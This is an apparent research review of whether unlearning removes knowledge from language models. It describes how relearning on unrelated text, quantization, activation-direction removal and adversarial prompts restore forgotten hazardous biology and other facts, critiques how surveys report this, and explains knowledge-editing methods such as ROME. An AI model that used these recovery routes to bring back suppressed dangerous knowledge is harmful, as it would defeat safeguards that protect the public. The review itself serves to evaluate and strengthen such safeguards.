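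In these tests, researchers take a model that appears to have forgotten A and train it on B, which does not contain A. If the model then knows A again, and the knowledge didn't come from B, it must still have been in the model. For example, training on a list of birthdays can get the model answering questions about birthdays again, but it can't teach the model the birthday of someone who isn't on the list. Roger argues in a blog post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that if the information is gone and the facts are independent of each other, training on some of the facts should leave accuracy on the rest low.

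The inference fails if B implies A or if the test otherwise supplies the answer. Several of the best-known experiments are open to one of these objections.

### Asking in a different way

In 2024, Lynch and colleagues tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Changing the format of the questions recovered some of the information, according to Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Lynch and colleagues also looked for the knowledge in the model's internal representations and could extract it about as often from the unlearned model as from the original, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

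Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another method, LLMU, on hazardous knowledge and on a new set of biology questions. Rewording a question in simple ways, or showing the model five worked examples first, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold. Such a rise is possible only if accuracy starts below 10%, and guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model choosing an option again rather than from recovered knowledge.

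Benchmarks often judge a model by one answer to each question. In 2025, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and found that models could still give forgotten information in some of them. If a model gives the woman's birthday 2% of the time, one answer will probably not reveal it, but the chance that it appears at least once in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This test also needs a control, because a model that picked days of the year at random would have a 24% chance of including the right one in 100 answers. Someone who doesn't already know the date would also have to work out which answer is correct, which is easier if the model gives it more often than any other.

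### Changing the model without new training text

Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values (16 for 4-bit compression). In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models after unlearning. Before quantization, models unlearned with methods that protect utility kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% afterward.

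Rounding a model's parameters can't add a forgotten fact, so when compression brings one back, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. This probably happens because unlearning with a retain loss changes most parameters very little. If the nearest available values are 0.4 and 0.5, and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.51 to 0.48, both numbers round to 0.5 and compression undoes the change. Plain gradient ascent seemed to withstand compression, but only because it had destroyed the model's general ability.

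Łucki and colleagues tried several ways of interfering with an open model, Zephyr-7B, after training it to forget hazardous biology. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training. The test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and the original model got 64.4% of them right:

| Accuracy on hazardous biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
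| After deleting a small share of the parameters | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| After removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After brief training on a few unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

In these tests, RMU protected the knowledge no better than refusal training did, and NPO did somewhat better than either. But when Łucki and colleagues tried to read RMU's answers directly from its inner layers, they got only 31.8% right. A researcher who ran only that test might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, so a failed recovery test is weak evidence of removal.

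Compressing a model through quantization can also fail to bring forgotten knowledge back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues put the open model Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent on paper abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. Quantization, reworded questions, worked examples and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions) never raised it above 0.03%, but further training raised it to 78.2%.

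### Training on other material

In Łucki and colleagues' last test, the few examples came from the retain set, which doesn't overlap with the knowledge being tested. The RMU model then answered about 400 more questions correctly. Even if some of the general biology in the examples helped, a handful of texts couldn't have contained that many answers, so most of the improvement must have come from knowledge the model already had.

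Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning because the training material looks harmless. They used gradient ascent to make Zephyr-7B forget hazardous material, then trained it on general public information about related subjects after checking that this text didn't directly answer the test questions. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning. However, the score depended on an answer's relevance to the question, so fluent answers may have scored well without containing the dangerous details.

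Their experiment with a Harry Potter novel avoids that problem because they compared the model's output with the novel's own words. They made a model memorise an excerpt and then forget it. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, its continuations of the text scored 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent. Training on machine-written facts about the main characters, such as their dates of birth, with no text from the excerpt, raised the score to 0.78. With NPO as the unlearning method, the same training raised it from 0.03 to 0.72. Nobody could reconstruct the novel's sentences from such facts, so the wording must have come from the model.

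Hu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with more controls. They trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" often appeared as a pair, and then made it forget the male names. Without further training, the model never produced the pair. After training on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it produced the pair every time, even though the new text didn't contain "Mark". Lists of women's names brought the pair back 20% of the time, and Japanese text or gibberish 9%. Recovery also depended on how often the original lists had repeated the pair, rising from zero with one repetition to 100% with seven.

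The amount of new text matters as well. Xu, Yue and colleagues trained the Yi-6B model that had fallen to zero on different kinds of text, and measured its accuracy on the forget set:

| Amount of new text, relative to the forget set | Text from the forget set | Text from the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
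| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The column for unrelated text is weaker evidence than it seems that the abstracts and code were still in the model. One hundred rounds of gradient ascent had ruined the whole model, including its ability to handle scientific English and code, and unrelated text may have repaired those general skills. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs might also do fairly well on them. Comparing accuracy with the original model's shows how much of it returned, but not how much depended on having seen the forget set.

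### When the test supplies the answer

Retraining a model on the forget set is the easiest of these tests to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Lynch and colleagues used the first three Harry Potter books to retrain the model that had forgotten the series. Hu and colleagues object that those books directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. A model with no prior knowledge of Harry Potter would also learn this from the books.

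*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* shows signs of the same problem. In one run, NPO with a retain loss lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set only from 78.9% to 77.6%. Training on the forget set then raised it to 83.8%, well above the original. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have reorganised the model's representations in a useful way. A simpler explanation is that the model learned more from another pass over the same text.

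The new text can also imply the answer without stating it. If the model has forgotten the woman's birthday but knows the date of the first Moon landing, it can work out her birthday from a text that says she was born that day. Such connections are hard to rule out for broad knowledge. General biology helps with hazardous biology, and a chemistry course would help anyone relearn a chemical procedure.

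The attacks that Chen and colleagues studied, which adjust the numbers representing a prompt's words, have a subtler version of this problem. Several thousand numbers often represent each word, and a date within a known century takes only about 15 bits to specify, so the input has plenty of room to encode it. An attacker who adjusts the numbers until the model gives the right date must already know the date, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it was stored in the model.

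Researchers often try many training settings and report the highest score, which tends to exaggerate recovery a little when the number of questions is small, even if the search is honest. The remedy for all these problems is to run exactly the same test, including the search for settings, on a model that never learned A. If that model also gets A right, the test has supplied the answer or made it easy to guess.

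### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

Deeb and Roger's experiment comes closest to such a test. They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. If the woman had been born a day later, the parameters after perfect unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the original parameters and U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps someone guess another. The definition is meant for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. For example, someone can tell from general knowledge that the World Health Organization wasn't founded a million years ago, but not whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

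Deeb and Roger tested the open model Llama 3 8B on four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge grouped by subject, hazardous knowledge with overlapping questions filtered out, and random birthdays for invented people. The model had learned the first three in its original training, and they fine-tuned it on the birthdays. They divided each collection into five parts, made the model forget all five, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Training on the four parts should get the model answering questions again without teaching it any facts from the fifth.

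They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, when these methods lowered retained accuracy by no more than 5%. With RMU, recovery on the event dates remained high even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce the model's retained accuracy to 25%.

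Recovery rates should be compared with the rate that guessing would give. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so if the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31%. Because the birthdays are invented, Deeb and Roger could run the test on a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, so the four parts contain almost no information about the fifth. The small excess over 25% could come partly from choosing the best run.

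In the birthday results, RMU's recovery rate was high, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers surprisingly both had rates below 35%. If the original model got 90% of the birthdays right, a model that never learned them would have a rate of about 35%, so the low rates are about what removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase are easier to remove than facts learned in the original training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then remove them, could therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. But fine-tuned material isn't always easy to remove. Hu and colleagues recovered an excerpt that they had taught their model by fine-tuning.

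Deeb and Roger also checked that the test works when the knowledge is certainly present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% for the others. The layers that had learned the dates didn't change in the second stage, so they must still have stored them. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the remaining forgotten ones to 83%.

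The test still can't prove that a method removed knowledge, because if the method hid each fact in a separate way, training on some facts might not expose the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming. The birthday control supports this independence but can't prove it for the other collections, and the 88% figure depends on it. Real events also lack a perfect control, because there is no copy of Llama 3 trained without text about the twentieth century. The 88% figure is still the best evidence that common methods hide most of what they are supposed to remove.

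### Why unrelated text works

BLUR, a stress-test dataset from 2025, sorts relearning texts into three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. Its creators reported that more relevant texts brought back more knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and found two faults in it. The sets of text differed in size, so a single pass through each gave some models more training updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it.

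They then gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest score. Relevant text lost most of its advantage. For Harry Potter, Latin filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter. Filler can't contain any of the answers, so this supports the inference that the knowledge was still in the model. However, the score measured overlap with the original model's wording, so part of the recovery may have come from the model writing normal sentences again.

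Their main experiment used TOFU. They made Llama 2 forget ten invented authors and then tested it on questions that asked for an author's full name. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. A second set asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered none of the names, while training on the second soon brought them back. Yet only the first set contained the forgotten names, sometimes next to the same birthplace mentioned in the test question. An answer counted only if it included the exact full name, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

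The wording of the answers may explain this. Each answer begins with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of this phrase much more than that of the name. Training on other authors restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name. Chang and Lee's finding about "was born in" fits this explanation, as does the experiment with "Anthony Mark", in which the second name came back with the first. The explanation could also account for why women's names worked better than gibberish in that experiment, because they formed the same kind of list.

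### Methods built to resist relearning

The obvious response is to vary the wording of the forget set. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had a language model rewrite it in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these versions, the names no longer came back when they trained the model on full-name questions about other authors. The method also did less damage to performance on retained TOFU questions, where the average score was 0.31 instead of 0.16. But rewriting reduced the similarity between the forget set and the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The attack may have failed because it no longer matched the wording used in unlearning, so a stronger test would vary the wording of the attack too.

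Other methods try to make the forgetting stable when the parameters change. Fan and colleagues applied sharpness-aware training to unlearning in 2025. Ordinary unlearning looks for parameters θ that give a low forget loss. The sharpness-aware version also requires a low loss at every nearby point:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L_forget(θ + d), for all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

The number ρ sets how large a change to the parameters the forgetting should withstand. Fan and colleagues found that this method made models more resistant to relearning. Its protection is limited because an attacker who trains for longer can move the parameters further than ρ.

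Invariance methods add a penalty during unlearning that favours parameters that training on another task would hardly change. The hope is that the forgetting will survive later fine-tuning, even on tasks the developer didn't anticipate. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested a version of NPO with this penalty by removing directions from its activations. It found no confirmed recovery, and removing random directions as a control had no significant effect for any method. But gradient difference, which has no such penalty, didn't show confirmed recovery either, so the result can't be credited to invariance.

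Earlier defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's harmful representations. After trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy from the defended model as they got by training the original model in the same way. They also note that another defence, TAR, fails against a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small number of parameters.

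Xu, Yue and colleagues found one method that seemed to produce lasting forgetting without ruining the model. It combines gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential parameters. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible, and this caution is justified because they tested relearning only with unrelated text or a small amount of retained text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy.

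They also proposed predicting recovery without relearning tests, by measuring how far a model's average activations move during unlearning. Within one model, larger movements generally meant less recovery, but the distances aren't comparable between models. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B moved by about 40 units and recovered almost completely, while Llama 3 8B Instruct moved by about 34 and its recovery stayed near zero. A developer would therefore have to run relearning tests on each model before using the measure.

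Distillation avoids reusing the old parameters. A developer unlearns the target, then trains a new model with random parameters to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model never held the knowledge, so it can acquire it only if those outputs still reveal it. In 2025, Lee, Foote and colleagues took a model with an unwanted skill and trained it to imitate one that had never learned the skill. This should be the ideal form of unlearning, but a little fine-tuning still brought the skill back. When they distilled the unlearned model into a new one, the skill was much harder to recover.

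The practical version starts from a partly randomised copy of the old model instead of a fresh one. More randomness makes the forgetting more robust but requires more training to repair the model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. For a large commercial model, that would still be close to the computation needed for retraining.

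## How openly the surveys report recovery

Most of the recovery experiments date from 2024, so the authors of later surveys could have reported them. A developer who picks a method from a survey needs to know about them, because a good benchmark score doesn't show whether the forgotten facts can come back. Five questions help to compare how openly the surveys deal with this:

1. Do the authors report that further training can restore forgotten knowledge?
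2. Do they give a figure for how much comes back?
3. Do they report it in the main discussion, or only among open problems and future work?
4. Does it affect how they describe or recommend methods?
5. Do the abstract and conclusion claim more than the rest of the text supports?

The table below answers these questions for five general surveys of language model unlearning, published between November 2023 and January 2026. These surveys were chosen for close reading, not counted systematically, so the table can't show how common any answer is across the field. Surveys also get revised, and the entry for Li, Geng and colleagues refers to the May 2025 version.

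| Survey | Further training restores knowledge? | Figure? | Effect on the account of methods | Abstract and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues (November 2023) | Not mentioned | None | Section 3.3 admits only that in-context methods don't erase knowledge | The abstract promises more than section 5 supports |
| Li, Geng and colleagues (May 2025) | Yes, in section 5.2, on evaluation | None | None: the ratings in section 3 ignore it | Neither mentions recovery |
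| Ren and colleagues (June 2025) | Yes, in section 7.1.2, in the main argument | None for further training; 54% for adversarial prompts, in section 7.1.1 | Strong: sections 7.2 and 7.3 reinterpret the main methods | Both match the body |
| Qiu and colleagues (October 2025) | Yes, in section 4.2.3, on evaluation | None | Partial: warnings about added modules (3.2.4) and guardrails (3.3) | Neither mentions recovery |
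| Lizzo and Heck (January 2026) | Yes, in section 5, among open problems | None | Slight: a warning about prompt-based methods (3.5) | The abstract lists relearning as an open problem; the conclusion mentions only robustness |

### What each team could have known

Si and colleagues don't mention recovery by further training, even in their list of future directions. The omission is excusable because they wrote in November 2023, when the newest methods they cover were a month old. Lynch and colleagues published their tests of the Harry Potter model in February 2024, followed by Łucki and colleagues in September and Deeb and Roger in October.

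Their abstract is harder to excuse because it goes beyond what they knew at the time. In it, they promise that harmful knowledge can be removed with minimal resources and "without affecting unrelated knowledge". Yet in their last section they warn that researchers had tested most methods only on small retain sets, so damage outside those sets could have gone unnoticed. They add that only two studies, both exploratory, had tried unlearning on large models that answer open-ended questions.

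Si and colleagues recognized that methods that only add examples to the prompt don't erase knowledge from the model. They seem to have assumed that changing the model's parameters does, although they cite no evidence for that. Thudi and colleagues had argued that no one can tell from a model's parameters whether a developer trained it on a particular example, but Si and colleagues cite them only for a classification of older methods.

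The other four surveys appeared at least seven months after Deeb and Roger's paper. All four report that forgotten knowledge can return after further training, but none reports how much of it returns.

### Ratings that ignore the warning

Li, Geng and colleagues describe recovery accurately. They explain that training a model on harmless, loosely related material, such as the question "What is avian influenza?", can bring back unlearned knowledge. They conclude that unlearning may suppress knowledge without fully removing it. They also cover recovery by compressing the model, deleting neurons and interfering with activations.

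Two sections earlier, however, Li, Geng and colleagues rate gradient ascent "high" for robust forgetting and write that it excels at this. Hu and colleagues had reversed unlearning done with gradient ascent specifically, and the survey cites an early version of their work as its evidence on relearning. By "robust", Li, Geng and colleagues appear to mean more than that the model reliably stops answering. Their section on evaluation contrasts robust forgetting with superficial suppression, and they rate input and output methods "low", presumably because these leave the knowledge in the model.

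The best overall ratings go to methods that first locate the responsible parameters and then change them, which get "high" for both robust forgetting and utility. One main example is DEPN, which switches off neurons linked to private information. According to Si and colleagues' table of methods, its inventors tested it on BERT-base, a small model, in a classification task. Another is WAGLE, which looked promising in later relearning tests, but only when the model was retrained on unrelated text or a little retained text. Neither result would justify a "high" for the whole group, and Li, Geng and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at their ratings.

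Their overview of benchmarks suggests how such a gap can arise in a survey. Only two of the ten benchmarks and sets of tests it covers include relearning. These two, by Lynch and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, both reuse existing data. For TOFU, the only adversarial test listed is paraphrasing the questions. Researchers can therefore report a method's results on a well-known benchmark without checking for recovery, and a survey of those results will contain little about it.

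Qiu and colleagues put the point more strongly in October 2025, writing that many methods merely suppress the surface expression of knowledge and that relearning experiments consistently bring back a significant part of it. In describing individual methods, they warn that anyone who switches off an added module can recover the original content, and that simple guardrails may be vulnerable to attack. They give no such warning for gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, although researchers had by then reversed unlearning by all three. The only weakness they mention for RMU is that it works less well in deeper layers.

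The teams also use the term "relearning" differently. Li, Geng and colleagues describe training on harmless, loosely related text. Qiu and colleagues include training on part of the forget set itself and putting a summary of a forgotten book in the prompt, though the summary can itself supply the answers. They warn in a later section that a very strong attack can force a model to produce arbitrary content, but they don't apply the same caution to relearning.

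### Recovery as evidence against removal

Ren and colleagues give recovery more weight than the other four teams do. They devote a whole section to whether methods intended to remove knowledge really do so, and they also raise the question in the abstract and conclusion. They use recovery as a reason to doubt that gradient ascent removes anything, while the other teams treat it mainly as something to test for.

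Ren and colleagues also give the only recovery figure in the five surveys. It comes from Yuan and colleagues, who recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by using an automated search to find text that makes a model give the forgotten answer when added to a question. Ren and colleagues don't say how often the model answered correctly without the added text, or how a model that had never learned the material would do under the same attack. They clearly know why such a control matters, because in the same section they discuss Chen and colleagues' work on attacks that contain the answer.

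The survey's paragraph on further training cites Hu et al. and Deeb and Roger but gives no numbers, although Deeb and Roger had published their recovery rates eight months earlier. Only one sentence, near the end, covers compression. It says that compression may make unlearning less effective, which understates an experiment in which compression brought back most of the forgotten knowledge.

The evidence leads them to accept open suppression where it meets the practical need. But their table of methods still describes gradient ascent as negating the influence of the forget set. Their list of evaluation methods covers robustness in a few lines and names adversarial prompts as the common approach, without mentioning relearning. A developer who worked from that list would leave out one of the tests that the survey's main argument depends on.

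In one place they slightly overstate the failure of gradient ascent. They write in one summary that it "often fails to truly remove" knowledge, and in the next that it does not remove knowledge. The evidence supports the weaker claim. When Deeb and Roger made a model forget random birthdays, gradient difference, a form of gradient ascent, left a recovery rate about as low as real removal would.

### Recovery after apparent success

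Lizzo and Heck wrote the most recent of the five surveys and had the most evidence to draw on. They list "adversarial relearning" as an open problem in their abstract, which neither Li, Geng and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues do. They discuss it in one paragraph of the body, which they begin by stating that forgotten information may re-emerge "even if forgetting succeeds".

Lizzo and Heck treat recovery as a problem that can arise after unlearning has succeeded, so the earlier result could stand and the developer would have a separate security problem. The other teams treat recovery as a sign that the model may never have forgotten the material.

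The evidence in that paragraph also fits its heading poorly. One of the two studies it cites attacked models that handle images as well as text, and the other added noise to bypass the forgetting process. As described, neither restored knowledge in a language model through further training. The paragraph doesn't mention the experiments by Łucki and colleagues or by Deeb and Roger. Elsewhere the survey describes BLUR, a benchmark that includes relearning texts, but gives no relearning results from it.

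Lizzo and Heck treat a statistical score as proof of forgetting when they compare methods on TOFU. They write that NPO's score indicates "effective removal of targeted author knowledge", but Hu and colleagues had already undone NPO on a Harry Potter excerpt, and Łucki and colleagues had partly undone it on hazardous biology. Lizzo and Heck rank their own method, UNLEARN, first in the same comparison, and they report no recovery test for any of the methods. A few paragraphs later, they acknowledge that measuring a drop in performance can't ensure that forgotten data is unrecoverable, which also applies to their own ranking.

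### Choosing a use by the risk of recovery

The security survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of whether current methods remove knowledge or only stop a model from expressing it under ordinary prompts. Its abstract reports that none of the groups of methods reviewed achieves true forgetting, defined as equivalence to the retrained reference, and that the usual benchmarks can't certify removal against relearning and similar attacks.

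One survey distinguishes three levels of forgetting and matches each to the uses it suits. Suppressing the model's answers is enough to keep it from reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions. Memorised personal data calls for weakening the model's internal representations of it. Hazardous knowledge and backdoors planted by an attacker require true forgetting, which no method in the survey reliably provides. A developer who wants to publish a model without weapons knowledge can therefore see that none of these methods is good enough. The other surveys list strengths and weaknesses without making that clear.

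Their standard for personal data looks too low. Shankar and colleagues expect attackers to recover such data through relearning, and a weakened trace of a birthday might be enough for that to work. Their verdict on true forgetting is also a little stronger than the evidence allows. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model as a reference, so a safer claim is that nobody has shown any of these methods to be equivalent to retraining.

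### How the surveys rate one another

Survey authors usually justify a new survey by comparing it with earlier ones, and several of these comparisons have a column for robustness or adversarial tests. Li, Geng and colleagues count the kinds of adversarial evaluation in each survey. They count seven in their own, five in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* by Liu and colleagues, and none in three others, including the one by Si and colleagues. They are right about that last survey, but they don't mention in the comparison that there was much less to report in 2023.

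It is unclear what the seven are. The section on adversarial evaluation describes eight techniques, and two of them, membership inference and a statistical comparison of a model's outputs, don't try to recover anything. Taken literally, the survey's description of the comparison counts a small difference between outputs before and after unlearning as success, so a model that had forgotten nothing would score best. Shankar and colleagues nevertheless repeat the figure of seven in their overview of earlier surveys.

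In a table in their March 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues rate six earlier surveys on several aspects of evaluation. Five are by Blanco-Justicia, Liu, Geng, Ren and Qiu, each with colleagues, and the sixth is by Le-Khac and Truong. All six appear to get "partial" for robustness. Xu and colleagues give their own survey full marks in every column. Three of those columns cover uses of unlearning that they present as their own addition to the literature, so the earlier surveys naturally do badly on them.

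Shankar and colleagues see some of the same surveys differently. They credit Le-Khac and Truong with making robustness one of four objectives and with being among the first to assess threat models. They say the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues doesn't examine robustness as an objective, but its April 2024 draft has a section on metrics and attacks for evaluating forgetting, and another on guarantees. Part of the disagreement is probably about the meaning of "robustness". Membership inference, which has its own subsection in the draft, is an attack that doesn't recover forgotten knowledge.

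Whether "partial" is fair to Ren and colleagues depends on what the mark measures. It belongs to a group of columns on how well each survey covers evaluation, and Xu and colleagues recognise four kinds of robustness test:

- Prompt attacks: Ren and colleagues discuss these at length.
- Relearning attacks: they use these as evidence, but leave them out of their list of evaluation methods.
- Quantization attacks: they mention these in one sentence.
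- Reasoning attacks, in which prompts for step-by-step reasoning draw out forgotten facts: they don't discuss these, although they mention a benchmark that focuses on reasoning.

By that standard, "partial" is fair. The surveys by Li, Geng and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues cover compression better, but they don't discuss reasoning attacks either. The date again explains some of this, since the paper that Xu and colleagues cite for reasoning attacks is from 2025. But the mark is a misleading guide to how seriously a survey takes recovery, because a survey whose central argument rests on recovery gets the same mark as one that rates gradient ascent "high" for robust forgetting. Shankar and colleagues leave Ren and colleagues out of their overview of earlier surveys, although both teams ask the same central question.

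Xu and colleagues handle recovery well in their descriptions of methods. They write that attacks can easily reactivate what an input or output filter suppresses, that fine-tuning without careful design may produce only superficial forgetting, and that methods that handle a series of requests remain vulnerable to relearning. Each warning appears beside the method it concerns, so a reader comparing methods will see it. But their abstract doesn't mention recovery.

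### Innocent explanations

Si and colleagues don't mention relearning, and the date of their survey fully explains why. But publication date can't explain much about how the surveys from 2025 and 2026 report recovery, because their authors knew that forgotten knowledge could return.

Lack of space is a better explanation for some gaps. The survey by Li, Geng and colleagues is short, and Xu and colleagues say they moved their full taxonomy to an appendix to save space. Limited space could explain why a team doesn't describe an experiment in detail, but not why its rating conflicts with the experiment, since "medium" takes up about as much space as "high". Lizzo and Heck also had room for a detailed comparison of scores on TOFU.

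All five surveys deal with private, copyrighted and harmful material, so none has a narrow scope that could justify saying less about recovery. A survey confined to copyright could concentrate on whether a model reproduces the original sentences because, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out, copyright protects the exact wording of a text, while a privacy breach can occur in any wording. Such a survey would still have to cover relearning, since Hu and colleagues used it to bring back the wording of a novel.

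Averaging results from experiments that used different scales would be meaningless, which is the most convincing excuse for leaving out figures. Surveys could still give one result with the numbers needed to interpret it, such as a model's accuracy on hazardous biology before RMU, after RMU and after brief further training, alongside the score expected from guessing.

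## Knowledge editing and its method taxonomies

Reviews of knowledge editing seldom examine whether old knowledge can come back, because the developer mainly wants the model to give a new answer, and what happens to the old one is secondary. But researchers have also proposed editing as a way to delete private facts, so it matters what an edit does to the fact it replaces.

### What an edit changes

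Wang and colleagues write an edit as

e = (s, r, o → o*)

where s is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o* the new one. To move the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, to Paris, a developer would specify (Space Needle, located in, Seattle → Paris). Researchers often test methods on false facts like this one because the model gives them a low probability beforehand, which makes the edit harder.

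Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide the possible inputs x into those inside the edit's scope and those outside it:

f_new(x) = the new answer, if x is in scope

f_new(x) = f_old(x), if x is out of scope

Here f_old is the original model and f_new is the edited one. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, "Where is the Space Needle?" and its rephrasings are in scope, and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is out of scope. The scope is less clear for "Which country is the Space Needle in?" The answer should change to France, but Wang and colleagues' formula requires the model to keep its old answer to every question that isn't about the edited subject and relation. The model would then place the tower in both Paris and the United States. A few pages later, they ask for edits to carry over to logically related facts, such as the party of a new president.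 Both requirements are reasonable, but the formula allows only one of them. Someone has to decide how far the change should reach, as with forgetting that Paris is the capital of France.

Editing methods also differ in how they apply edits. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to work by Sinitsin and colleagues in 2020, which corrected one mistake at a time. Later researchers applied edits together in a batch, one after another, or in a series of batches. Applying edits in a series is the most realistic case for a model in daily use, and each new edit must then preserve the earlier ones.

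### Memories, editor networks and direct edits

Most editing methods belong to one of three families. External memory methods leave the model unchanged and store the new facts separately. In SERAC, a classifier compares each question with the stored edits. If one applies, a separate model uses that edit to answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. IKE places the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt instead of using a separate model.

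Another family trains a second network, the editor, to work out how the parameters should change:

θ_new = θ + H(∇L)

θ is the model's parameters, ∇L is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use, and H is the editor network. The editor learns to turn the raw gradient into a more selective change. A gradient has as many numbers as the parameters it changes, which makes a simple editor for a large model impractically big. MEND gets round this by breaking each gradient into much smaller pieces.

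Locate-and-edit methods look for the parameters that produce a fact and change them directly. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first wanted to know which parts of a model matter when it recalls a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

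- In the clean run, they recorded the model's activations at every word and layer, and the probability of "Seattle".
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so the model could no longer tell what the sentence was about.
- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, then let the model finish its computation.

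If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, the restored activation carries information that the model needs. The activation's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts that the model could state correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs at that token, ten layers at a time because the output of any single feed-forward layer had almost no effect. The feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. The model seems to build up its answer over several layers.

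### A feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues propose that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject and attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. A feed-forward layer has two main matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the model's current activation into a list of numbers, the key k. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value Wk, which the layer adds to the activation. For the Space Needle, the key would identify the tower and the value would contain the model's stored information about it, including its city.

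ROME changes W so that the same key retrieves a new value. It uses the formula

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

with

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols mean the following:

- W is the second matrix before the edit, and W' is the same matrix after it.
- k is the subject's key. Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the resulting keys, so that the edit works in different contexts.
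- v is the new value. A search finds a v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output, without changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the layer already uses. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.
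- Λ (capital lambda) is the gap between the new value and the value that the layer gives now, divided by a single number so that the edit has exactly the right size.

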